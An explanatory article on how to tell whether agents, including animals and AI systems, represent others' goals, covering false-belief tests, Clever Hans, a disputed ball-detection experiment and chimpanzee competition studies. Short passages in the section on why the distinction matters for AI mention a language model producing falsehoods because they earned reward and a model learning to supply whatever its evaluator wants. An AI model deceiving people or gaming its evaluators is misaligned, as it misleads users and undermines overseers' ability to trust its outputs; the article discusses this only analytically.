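# What counts as evidence that an AI agent represents other agents' goals

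## What it means to say that an agent represents another's goals

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in ways that tend to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a chimpanzee, a robot or a chess program. Agents that share a world benefit from predicting one another, and one way to do this is to work out what another agent is trying to achieve. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. It is hard to tell whether apes, infants and artificial systems do it too, because an animal or a program can often make the same predictions by following a simple rule about what it sees, without understanding what anyone wants. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell the two apart, and AI researchers now face the same problem.

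### Goals, beliefs and behaviour rules

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. Neither produces an action alone. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. If she had the same desire but thought the beer was in the cellar, she would go downstairs.

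Attribution means treating another agent as having a particular goal or belief, and using that to predict or explain what it does. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes watching a woman search through her purse and thinking that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. Psychologists call the general capacity for attribution "theory of mind", a name from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) paper on chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because whoever infers one can use it to make predictions.

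A behaviour rule links observable cues to another agent's likely action without attributing a goal or belief to that agent. "People who put on their coats soon leave" is a behaviour rule, while "she wants to go home" attributes a goal. Both usually lead to the same prediction, that she will soon leave.

Correct answers in Premack and Woodruff's own experiment had several possible explanations. A chimpanzee named Sarah watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. But she had climbed and reached for things in her own cage, so she might simply have been completing a familiar sequence. Or she might have picked what she herself would do in the actor's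 place. Premack and Woodruff called this empathy and proposed to test it by changing the actor. If Sarah made the same choice whoever was on the screen, she would not be drawing on what that particular person knew.

They also thought that, on the empathy reading, Sarah had a thought about the actor's purpose but none about the actor's knowledge. The philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, replied that no such halfway position exists. Actions show what an agent wants only given assumptions about what it thinks, and vice versa. Dragging a box under a banana is evidence that someone wants the banana only if that person thinks the box will help. So an experiment on goals that ignores beliefs leaves half of the explanation uncontrolled. Bennett suggested an experiment in which the chimpanzee sees a change, such as a key turning in a lock, while the other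 party is not looking.

### Sally and Anne

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a test along these lines for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified it into what became the standard version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

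If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child who knew nothing about beliefs could answer "basket" by pointing to where the marble is, so the question would not test whether the child understands beliefs. Once Anne moves it, a child going by the marble's location would predict that Sally will go to the box, while a child going by Sally's belief would predict the basket. Sally's goal is the same either way. Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning behind this false-belief test, which is that a child who passes understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action. According to Wellman, younger children consistently choose the place where the object really is, and the change to correct answers typically comes in the preschool years.

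Both outcomes need care. A child who fails may have trouble with something other than belief, since, as Bloom and German point out, the task also requires following two characters, working out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remembering both places. A child who passes may be using a cleverer rule. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, discusses one that Perner formulated: a person who watches an object go into one place, and does not watch it move to another, will go to the first place to get it. That rule mentions only looking and going, and it yields the right answer about Sally. (Whether any experiment could rule out every rule of this sort became a long dispute, chiefly over chimpanzees.)

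Heyes adds that some rival explanations appeal to general processes such as attention, not to rules about people. In one experiment, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a human figure in the middle of the room faced only some of the dots, as if they could not help registering what the figure saw. Later experimenters replaced the figure with an arrow, which cannot see but does draw attention to one side, and found an equally strong effect.

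### Two robots and two targets

The logic of the Sally-Anne test also applies to goals. Suppose that one robot, the watcher, has to predict where another robot, the mover, will go. The room has a red target and a blue one. In each episode, one of them is the mover's goal, and the mover always drives to it. Before each episode, the watcher sees the mover choose once between red and blue at equal distances, which gives the watcher evidence about the mover's goal.

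The watcher learns through reward. After each prediction, a training program scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then adjusts the watcher's internal settings to make whatever produced high scores more likely next time. The score depends only on the answer, not on how the watcher arrived at it.

Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 training episodes the mover's goal happens to be the nearer target. In the other 100, the conflict cases, the goal is the farther one. A watcher that has learned only that the mover goes to the nearer target predicts 90% of the episodes correctly but gets every conflict case wrong.

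| How the watcher predicts | Right in the 900 ordinary episodes | Right in the 100 conflict cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the nearer target | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Attributes a goal and never errs | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| Attributes a goal and errs one time in ten | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Names the nearer target in ordinary episodes, guesses in conflict cases | 900 | 50 | 95% |

The nearer-target rule and the slightly unreliable goal attributor have the same overall score, and a watcher that merely guesses in the conflict cases beats both. If *a* is accuracy in ordinary episodes and *c* is accuracy in conflict cases, the overall score is 0.9*a* + 0.1*c*, so the conflict cases can change the total by at most ten points, even though only they can distinguish the two explanations. More ordinary episodes would not help, because in them the goal is also the nearer target, and success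 fits both explanations equally well. Distance is a confound here, meaning that it varies with the factor being tested and could produce the result by itself.

Conflict cases exclude only the rule they conflict with. If the mover always turns towards its goal before setting off, the rule "it goes where it is facing" predicts correctly in all 1,000 episodes, so the experimenter needs new cases in which the mover starts out facing the wrong way.

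### Four claims of different strength

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have built a series of partial models without formally defining what they were trying to build. Some of the resulting confusion is easy to avoid by distinguishing the meanings of "the watcher represents the mover's goal." There are at least four, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

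The weakest claim is only that the watcher behaves as if it knew the mover's goal. A high score supports this claim, and the nearer-target rule satisfies it most of the time. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes matching what people do from matching the computation they use to do it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a score can track the ability it is supposed to measure. Language models played a repeated game as an employee who works or shirks, against a computerised employer who inspects or does not. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 per round, but its predictions were right less than half the time. The researchers therefore also tested which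 of several mathematical models best fitted the sequence of choices, including a learner that tracks only its own payoffs and a player that forms beliefs about the opponent. This comparison narrows the possible explanations, but it still infers the process from the choices.

A stronger claim is that the watcher contains information about the mover's goal. Suppose the watcher runs on a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. For each input, every unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. Activations change with the input, while the strengths of the connections between units are fixed after training. Researchers can record the activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the mover's goal from them.

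A successful reading proves less than one might think. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without representing it. The usual measure of such information is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In the robot example, let red and blue each be the goal half the time, and let each be the nearer target half the time. The uncertainty about the goal is then 1 bit. Take a unit whose activation records only which target is nearer. It matches the goal in 90% of episodes, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the goal. A researcher could read the mover's goal from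 that unit with 90% accuracy, although the watcher has registered nothing except distances.

To say that the watcher represents the mover's goal is also to claim that the watcher uses the information it carries about that goal. Yetman illustrates use with a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the printing works. A traveller navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, and someone who soaks up spilled milk with it isn't using it as a map. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation of a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary.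 The practical test is to alter the state and see whether behaviour changes to match. One way to do this is patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. If a state stands for "the mover wants red", replacing it with its "blue" counterpart should make the watcher predict blue.

An agent can also use a representation of another's goals to a greater or lesser degree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to predict another agent's mental states from the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. A system might correctly answer that Sally will look in the basket, then play a game against her as though she knew about the box.

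A watcher can use information to predict what a mover will do even if that information is not about the mover's goal. For example, altering a unit that records "red is nearer" would also change the watcher's prediction. The strongest claim is therefore that the information works as an attribution of a goal to an agent. It must be tied to a particular agent, so that a watcher facing two movers, one after red and one after blue, keeps their goals separate from each other and from its own. It must combine with that agent's beliefs. If someone swaps the targets while the mover is away, the watcher should expect the mover to head for where it last saw red. It must also carry over to situations in which the old cues are missing or misleading. If a locked door now blocks the way to red, a watcher that attributes the goal can predict that the mover will go for the key, even if it has never seen a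 mover do that.

Carry-over to new situations matters because of how attributing mental states organises an agent's knowledge. The psychologist Andrew Whiten, whose proposal Heyes discusses, treats an attributed mental state as an intermediate step between many cues and many responses. Ten cues and ten responses need a hundred links if each cue connects directly to each response, but only twenty if they all connect through a state such as "it wants red". A new cue that leads to that state is then linked to all ten responses. Heyes objects that an agent may succeed with a new cue only because the cue resembles an old one or has occurred alongside it before. A new situation is therefore a better test the fewer surface features it shares with the training.

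Heyes favours an intermediate standard for how rich an attribution must be, taken from Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly. An animal meets it by keeping track of where another agent last encountered an object and expecting the agent to act as if the object were still there, without having to think of beliefs as such. A watcher that did this would handle the swapped targets correctly. Heyes concedes, though, that one could rewrite these principles as behaviour rules. This reflects a deeper disagreement between philosophers who hold that a belief is an inner representation that causes behaviour and those who hold that having a belief is just being disposed to act in a certain pattern of ways. On the second view, evidence from inside the network matters less, but the pattern would still have to extend to the conflict cases, where the nearer-target rule fails on either view.

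### Why the difference matters for AI

Cooperation is the simplest case. A robot that helps a teammate by following the nearer-target rule will be useful nine times in ten but will get in the way whenever the teammate wants something unusual. Cuzzolin argues that a machine theory of mind would improve prediction most in rare situations like this, where past observations give little guidance, and counts this as a reason to think it would be useful for AI safety.

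The distinction affects whether a behavior should be called deception, which in the full sense means acting in order to give someone a false belief. In a 1979 experiment that Heyes recounts, chimpanzees learned to point to the container with food when the trainer wore green and shared the food, and to the empty container when the trainer wore white and kept any food he found. They could have been trying to mislead a rival, but they could equally have learned to associate white clothes and pointing at the empty container with getting food. The same question arises when a language model produces falsehoods because they earned reward in training. The answer affects how the model is likely to behave when its training did not cover the listener or the lie.

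The question also arises for models under evaluation. A model trained by reward may learn that certain features of an answer, such as length or a confident tone, tend to score well, or it may learn to work out what its evaluator wants and supply that. The two kinds of model can give identical answers as long as the evaluator's wishes stay the same. If both find out that the evaluator now wants short, tentative answers, the first will keep writing long, confident ones and the second will switch.

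## Clever Hans and a mistimed attention check: cues supplied by the procedure

The best-known case of an animal giving people the answers they hoped for is Hans, a horse that drew crowds to a Berlin courtyard in 1904. By tapping a forefoot, Hans seemed to add, handle fractions, spell, and name the day of the week for a given date. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former schoolteacher, had taught him for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame. Trickery seemed unlikely because von Osten charged no admission and asked scientists to investigate, and because Hans answered several other people correctly when von Osten was away.

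Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes the experiments he ran with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. He began by varying whether anyone present knew the answer. In one test, he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. In another, von Osten whispered a number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered a second, and they asked for the sum, which neither man knew. They also gave Hans similar problems when the questioner knew the answer.

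| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The number-card test was particularly well controlled because the two conditions alternated with the same questioner and the same card. When von Osten had not seen that the card showed an 8, Hans tapped 14. After von Osten looked at it, Hans tapped 8. In another test, Hans had to spell whispered words using a numbered chart of letters. Pfungst knew the positions of only *a* and *s*, and Hans got only those two letters right.

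In one series, Hans gave the correct weekday for four of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know those four. Pfungst concluded that nobody present should know the answer. Researchers now call this precaution blinding, which means withholding the answer or the experimental condition from anyone who might pass it on.

### From the questioner to the movement

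Hans was evidently getting his answers from people, but it was not clear how. To find out whether he needed to see them, Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers. The questioner first stood out of view, then stepped forward and asked again. Hans strained so hard to see round the blinkers that Pfungst sometimes could not tell whether he had seen the questioner, so he sorted the 102 tests into three groups. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests when he had seen the questioner, 6% of the 35 when he had not, and 18% of the 11 doubtful ones. He wore the blinkers in every test, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

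An earlier attempt shows how a poor control can mislead. Von Osten first supplied blinkers that were too small, so in 39 of 108 tests it was doubtful whether Hans could see anyone. Hans was right in 72% of those 39, and von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans was right more than half the time without seeing anyone, and apparently did not need visual signals.

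Hans's accuracy also fell with distance. He responded accurately to a questioner up to three and a half metres away, got only a third of the answers right at four to four and a half metres, and got none right beyond that. Von Osten asked most of the questions in this series, thinking it was a test of hearing.

By then Pfungst had spotted the signal. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the number von Osten expected, his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. To check that the jerk came before Hans stopped, one observer with a stopwatch watched the questioner while another watched the horse. The jerk clearly came first when the questioner was Pfungst or a regular visitor named Schillings. The order was less clear for von Osten, whose movements were so small that one observer's first series had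 it reversed every time. In the second series, after practice, all three observers recorded the expected order more often than the reverse.

The stronger evidence came from making the movements on purpose. Lowering the head slightly started Hans tapping in 29 of 30 tests, with or without a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. He could also be made to tap 14 when asked for three plus four. Leaning further forward made him tap faster. Von Osten leaned further when he expected a long count, which explained why Hans hurried through large numbers, a habit admirers had taken for a sign of intelligence.

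Pfungst then took the horse's part himself in a laboratory. One at a time, 25 people stood beside him and thought of a number while he tapped with his hand, stopping when he thought he saw a signal. All but two made the same involuntary head movements, usually of a millimetre or less, and none of them worked out what he was watching. With practice he could tell whether someone had reached five by adding three and two or two and three. In a related experiment people thought of words such as "up" or "no", and those he had told about the movements found it very hard to suppress them. Telling Hans's questioners to keep still would therefore have been a less reliable control than keeping the answer from them.

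### What Hans responded to

Hans needed to see a person who knew the answer. This could mean that he understood what the questioner wanted or that he was responding to the questioner's movements. When the movements didn't match what the questioner wanted, Hans followed the movements. Count zu Castell, whose head often jerked too early or too late, tried nine times to get the number 15 and failed every time. Hans would also start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note, although nobody wanted him to.

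Hans could have followed a behaviour rule, tapping when the person bent forward and stopping when the person's head jerked up. This rule predicts his mistakes as well as his successes. Many of his wrong answers were off by exactly one, as expected if the jerk came a moment early or late. He could also have taken the stoop as a request to begin and the jerk as a request to stop, but nothing in the results requires this. So an animal's success can depend entirely on a person without the animal attributing anything to that person.

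A Clever Hans confound is a cue of this sort that comes from how people run a test and happens to correlate with the right answer. It need not come from anyone's body, and can occur with no questioner in the room.

### An onlooker's belief about a ball

*The social sense* (Kovács, Téglás and Endress, 2010) reported that adults and seven-month-old infants automatically keep track of what an onlooker believes, even when the belief has no bearing on their task. Twenty-four adults watched short animations showing a ball, a small screen on a table, and a cartoon onlooker (a Smurf). The ball rolled behind the screen or out of the scene, and at some point the onlooker left. The onlooker then came back, the screen dropped, and participants pressed a key as fast as they could if they saw the ball. The ball was there half the time, regardless of what had happened earlier.

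Since the ball could move while the onlooker was away, the participant and the onlooker could have different beliefs about where it was. Unsurprisingly, participants were quicker to spot a ball where they expected one. The important comparison was between two conditions in which the participant expected no ball. Participants responded faster if the onlooker expected one than if the onlooker did not. Their own expectation was the same in both conditions, so Kovács and colleagues credited the difference to the onlooker's belief.

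Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Reconsidering Automatic Theory of Mind*, repeated the adult experiment three times, twice online and once in a laboratory, and reproduced every comparison in the original. But participants were also slow when they and the onlooker both expected the ball, which should have made them fastest. So the team changed the task in ways that should have altered the effect. The pattern stayed the same when participants responded to the ball's absence, even though an onlooker who expected a ball should then have been no help. It also stayed the same when a wall hid the ball from the onlooker throughout.

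The cause seemed to be a minor part of the procedure, an attention check. To make sure that participants were watching, Kovács and colleagues had asked them to press a second key when the onlooker left. The onlooker's belief depends on when he leaves, so the check came at different times in different conditions. In the online videos that Phillips and colleagues made, he left after 10.8 seconds when only he would expect the ball, 13.2 seconds when only the participant would, and 16.7 seconds when both or neither would. The screen dropped at 21.2 seconds. Responses were slow in the two conditions in which participants had pressed the second key most recently.

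To test this explanation, the team added the reaction times in those two slow conditions and subtracted the times in the other two. They called the result the crossover.

| Version of the task | Does the timing of the extra key press differ between belief conditions? | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, three runs | Yes | 66 to 175 ms |
| Wall blocks the onlooker's view | Yes | 109 ms |
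| No extra key press | No key press | 22 ms, not reliable |
| Key press when the onlooker returns | No | 12 ms, not reliable |
| No onlooker; key press when a lightbulb comes on | Yes | 86 ms |
| Onlooker present; lightbulb timed independently of beliefs, two runs | No | 5 and −33 ms, neither reliable |

The lightbulb versions provide the strongest evidence. With no onlooker, and so no belief to track, the crossover returned when the bulb lit up at the times the onlooker had previously left. When the onlooker was present but the bulb's timing was unrelated to his beliefs, the crossover disappeared. But when the same people did the task with and without the attention check, the crossover was 140 milliseconds with the check and still 62 milliseconds without it.

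The size of the effect also fits this explanation. In the last two runs, detection of the ball slowed by about 10 to 12 milliseconds for each second that the key press was delayed. In the original arrangement, the key presses in the two slow conditions came a combined 9.4 seconds later than those in the other two. That difference predicts a crossover of roughly 90 to 115 milliseconds, well within the range of the first three runs.

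### The reply with equal timing

Nijhof, Brass and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Mentalizing Ability*, doubted that timing could fully explain the effect. Phillips and colleagues had suggested that people are slow to make one quick response just after making another. Nijhof and colleagues replied that such slowing usually lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most, whereas the shortest gap in their own videos was over three seconds. This is a fair objection to the proposed mechanism, but it does not undermine the lightbulb finding that a later key press slows people down. They also found the original effect without any crossover, which is harder to explain by timing. However, their onlooker still left at different times in different conditions, so their experiment could not settle whether timing was responsible.

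In *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues made each event happen at the same moment in all four conditions and kept the key press at the onlooker's departure. They objected that removing or postponing the key press, as Phillips and colleagues had done, gave participants no reason to watch the onlooker when he formed his belief. The objection also applies to the lightbulb versions, since participants there were waiting for a bulb.

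With the timing equalised, 57 adults were still 9 milliseconds faster overall when the onlooker expected the ball. In the comparison that Kovács and colleagues relied on, the difference was 12 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 23. The participants' own expectations made a difference of about 30 milliseconds. The attention check cannot have produced the 12-millisecond difference, and Phillips and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, because the margins of error on their last two crossover estimates were around 35 and 43 milliseconds. Still, the effect is small, comes from one sample and has a confidence interval that nearly reaches zero, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

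Brain imaging has not resolved the dispute. In 2014 Kovács and other colleagues dropped the attention check for a scanning study and, as Phillips and colleagues note, found no reliable differences in reaction time. According to Nijhof and colleagues, the same study did find activity in regions that are consistently active when people reason explicitly about beliefs. As for the infants, Phillips and colleagues say that their experiments do not undermine that part of the original report. (Infants press no keys, and tests of infants have difficulties of their own.)

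### The path of the ball

Blinding removes cues from people who know the answer, and matched timing removes cues from the schedule, but neither changes what the participant sees happen in the task. In the equal-timing videos, the participant expects no ball in two of the conditions. In the first, the onlooker leaves while the ball is behind the screen, so he expects it to be there, and the ball then rolls out of the scene. In the second, he watches the ball roll out of the scene, so he expects no ball, and after he leaves it comes back and rolls out again. A participant who ignored the onlooker would still have seen the ball leave once in the first condition and twice in the second, and that difference alone might make them slower to notice the ball after the second.

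Other tasks have the same weakness. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?* reports some evidence that viewers who seem to anticipate where a mistaken person will go may only be looking where the object last was. The wording of a story about Sally may also follow a pattern that points a language model to the answer.

The wall that Phillips and colleagues used could separate the two explanations for the ball task. If the wall hid the ball from the onlooker and all the timings were equal, the ball could follow exactly the same paths while the onlooker had no way of knowing where it was. If the 12-millisecond difference remained with the wall in place, it would have to come from the ball's movements, but its disappearance would be much better evidence of belief tracking. El Kaddouri and colleagues did not include that condition.

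## Chimpanzees competing for food, and the behaviour-rule objection

In Premack and Woodruff's photograph test, the actor was never wrong about his own situation, so Sarah could have solved his problem just as well by thinking only about the bananas. Bennett wanted a test in which the chimpanzee sees a change that the other party misses, and two other philosophers, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, made similar proposals the same year. Dennett also held that the task must be new to the animal. As Tauzin (2025) explains in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, success on a familiar task may reflect only what has brought rewards in the past.

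In the 1990s chimpanzees did badly on tests of whether they understood what others see and know. They begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. In another study they came to prefer asking a person who had watched the food being hidden over one who had not, but only after scores of trials with feedback. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that the tests were at fault because they required a chimpanzee to expect help from a human with food, whereas chimpanzees mostly compete for food that one animal can keep for itself.

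### Who saw the food

In a study published in 2000, Hare and others put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on either side of a third room, which held two pieces of food. One piece was in the open, and the other was on the subordinate's side of a barrier, where the dominant could not see it. Dominants usually take all the food they can see. The subordinates went for the piece behind the barrier much more often than the piece in the open, and they seemed to know that a transparent barrier does not hide food. They had a small head start, so they chose before they could see where the dominant went. In some trials the dominant's door was also shut when the subordinate chose, so the subordinate had no behaviour to react to.

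The 2001 experiments tested whether subordinates also remember what a dominant has seen. Two opaque cloth bags stood two metres apart in the middle cage, closer to the dominant's door than to the subordinate's. An experimenter put a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one bag. The subordinate always watched through a gap under her door and could see whether the dominant's door was open.

| Condition | What the dominant saw |
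|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing: her door was shut while the experimenter hid the fruit |
| Control for uninformed | The hiding of the fruit |
| Misinformed | The hiding of the fruit, but not its later move to the other bag |
| Control for misinformed | Both the hiding and the move |

When the subordinate chose, she saw the same fruit on her side of a bag and the same closed door opposite in every condition. The dominant's door stayed closed until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, giving her a head start. To stop subordinates from relying on this head start, the experimenters included trials in which the fruit lay in the open and both animals entered together.

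Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings. Eight subordinates got the fruit more often when the dominant had not seen the hiding than when she had, and the ninth showed no difference. The misinformed condition and its control also differed in the predicted direction for eight subordinates, with one tie. In some control trials the subordinate stayed in her own cage for the full 30 seconds, staring at the dominant's closed door. The results did not change noticeably over four sessions, which is evidence against learning during the experiment.

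A dominant who watches the food being hidden might simply frighten the subordinate. This could explain the uninformed condition, in which the subordinate never saw the dominant watching, but it explains the misinformed condition less easily, because there the dominant watched the hiding just as she did in the control. She might still have claimed the original spot by staring at it, leaving the new spot free. Hare and colleagues answered this objection with a control from the earlier study, in which only the dominant could see the food. The subordinates then chose at random, so the dominant's behaviour towards the food apparently neither drew them to the spot nor kept them away.

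In a second experiment, the dominant always watched the fruit being hidden, but during a 90-second delay the experimenters sometimes replaced her with another dominant who had not been there. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well against both. A rule such as "avoid food if some dominant was watching" can't explain this difference, because a dominant was watching in both conditions.

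In a third experiment, the experimenter hid two pieces of fruit, and the dominant had seen only one of them in its final place. Subordinates failed to show a reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues noticed that dominants had started to follow the subordinate, which they did in 34% of trials. If a dominant does this, it hardly matters what she has seen. This is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers proposed it after the fact, and they allowed that chimpanzees might also be unable to keep track of two hidings at once.

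The misinformed condition resembles a false-belief test, since the dominant should expect the fruit to be in its old place. But a subordinate can succeed by recognising only that the dominant doesn't know where the fruit is now. Call and Tomasello argue in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* that a subordinate who understood the false belief would have succeeded almost every time, because she could have predicted that the dominant would go to the wrong bag. They concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge, but that nobody had yet shown they understand false beliefs.

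### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, objected that even the more modest conclusion does not follow. They thought that the flaw lay in the type of experiment, so that better controls would not remove it. Philosophers call their objection the logical problem, and Povinelli developed it further with Derek Penn. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, who rejects it, sets out the reasoning in a form close to this:

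1. A chimpanzee cannot observe what a dominant sees. It has to infer this from something observable, such as the dominant's having faced the food with nothing in the way.
2. The inference is useful only if the chimpanzee also expects a dominant who has seen food to go for it.
3. A chimpanzee that knows both of these things can link the cue directly to the action: dominants who have faced the food go for it.
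4. This direct link is a behaviour rule, and it leads to the same choice as the attribution of seeing.
5. The choice therefore cannot show whether the chimpanzee attributed anything.

In Halina's notation, an animal that could reason from a situation *s* through a mental state *cs* to a behaviour *b* could also reason directly from *s* to *b*. Povinelli and Vonk applied this to each of the competition experiments. In the misinformed condition, the rule is that a dominant is less likely to go after food if it was not present and facing the food when the food arrived in its current place. When the experimenters switch dominants, the subordinate needs to remember only that Joe was there and facing the food, while Mary was not. Any new control would have to change something observable in order to change what the other animal can see or know, and a new rule could then refer to that observable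 change.

Povinelli and Vonk thought that chimpanzees form general concepts of behaviour, so their rules need not be crude. For example, chimpanzees may group pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display and expect a charge to follow. Povinelli and Vonk also suggested why people find the richer explanation so natural. Humans and chimpanzees may share an old system for predicting behaviour, and only humans may have added a way of explaining that behaviour by mental states. If so, chimpanzees would do many of the things that people do, and people would explain those actions by mental states.

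Povinelli and Vonk think that people, too, rely on behaviour alone in much of their social life and consider mental states mainly in unfamiliar situations. Andrews points out in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that, if so, predictions in familiar situations would be poor evidence that humans attribute mental states. Andrews argues that people attribute mental states mainly to explain behaviour, not to predict it, and suggests giving chimpanzees the chance to look for an explanation when somebody acts strangely.

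### One state or many rules

A common reply to the behaviour-rule objection is that attributing mental states is simpler, because one attributed state, "she has seen it", could replace a long list of separate rules about heads, eyes, doors and barriers. Povinelli and Vonk answered that a chimpanzee can attribute that state only by first recognising the behaviour that indicates it. A chimpanzee that attributes mental states therefore needs the same general concepts of behaviour as one that follows behaviour rules, plus the concept of a mental state.

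Whiten argued that an intermediate step reduces the number of links needed between cues and responses. This does not settle the matter, because "she was facing it" can serve as the intermediate step just as well as "she has seen it". Povinelli and Vonk accepted that some imaginable results would be simpler to explain if chimpanzees attributed mental states to others, but they denied that the actual results were of that kind.

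The more substantial reply is that the evidence is varied. Call and Tomasello listed ten findings on goals and 16 on perception and knowledge. In one, chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor in a booth by reaching through a tunnel. They could not see the competitor, but they reached more often through an opaque tunnel than through a clear one that would have exposed their arms. In another, the competitor sat with her head between her knees, and chimpanzees chose a silent door over a noisy one from the first trials. A separate behaviour rule might explain each finding, but Call and Tomasello objected that there was no evidence for most of these rules, and that by the same reasoning young children would have no understanding of other people.

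Halina makes the logic of this reply clearer. If a chimpanzee treats a person with closed eyes, a person facing away and a person behind a barrier in the same way, the experimenter should look for what the three cases have in common, such as the person's inability to see. No single experiment can establish that the chimpanzee is responding to this shared feature, because each has some observable difference of its own, but a collection of experiments might.

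The philosopher Robert Lurz replied that the three cases also share something observable, the lack of a clear line from open eyes to the object. A chimpanzee could respond to this "line of gaze" as a fact about geometry without any idea that the other animal has an experience of seeing. The noisy door needs a different rule, about sounds that carry, but an explanation that attributes mental states would also need a second state, hearing. By my count, neither explanation is much simpler than the other.

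Varying the experiments rules out narrow rules, such as those about head direction or the presence of a barrier, but leaves a rule almost as broad as the mental state itself. Halina notes that Penn and Povinelli's definition of theory of mind requires only an internal state that varies reliably with another's mental state, and a general sensitivity to line of gaze would come close to meeting it. Stronger evidence requires a case in which another animal's line of gaze to an object doesn't show whether it sees the object. Povinelli and Vonk proposed such a case, now known as the goggles test, in which a chimpanzee can tell only from its own experience whether another can see through a covering.

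One finding about goals is harder to explain by a rule about what others will do. Six chimpanzees raised by humans watched a person operate devices in unusual ways, such as turning on a light with his foot. They copied the unusual action more often when his hands were free than when he was holding a heavy bucket, as if they recognised that the bucket had forced him to use his foot. Call and Tomasello argue that a rule for predicting other people gives a chimpanzee no guidance about what to do itself. They are right, but the bucket might also have drawn attention away from the foot, which would reduce copying even if the chimpanzees never considered the person's reasons.

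### Could the experiments have gone the other way?

In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina gives a different reply, using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A result supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have exposed the hypothesis had it been false. Suppose a runner's weight reads 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that she lost less than five kilograms, because the scale would have shown a loss that large. They also fit the claim that she lost less than half a kilogram, but they are no evidence for it.

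Halina argues that the chimpanzee experiments tested attribution in this way, because it would have counted against attribution if subordinates had taken the fruit equally often whatever the dominant had seen. Sceptics, by contrast, count failures as support for behaviour rules and then devise a rule for each success. Halina compares them to a man who fires at a board and then draws the target around the holes.

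In a comment on Halina's paper, Lurz used the 2000 experiment to show what this leaves out. Subordinates that did not attribute seeing to the dominant might have ignored its view altogether. The experiment was a severe test against that possibility, because it would probably have revealed such indifference. But it was no test against the line-of-gaze rule, because subordinates following that rule would have behaved exactly as the chimpanzees in the experiment did.

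The same point applies to the statistics. Halina puts the severity of a typical experiment above 95%, because psychologists usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which here means finding a difference when the dominant's view has no effect on the subordinate. If subordinates follow a line-of-gaze rule, the dominant's view does affect them, and the 95% figure is not evidence about why. Halina relies on more than one experiment, but adding experiments helps only if some of them would have come out differently under the line-of-gaze rule.

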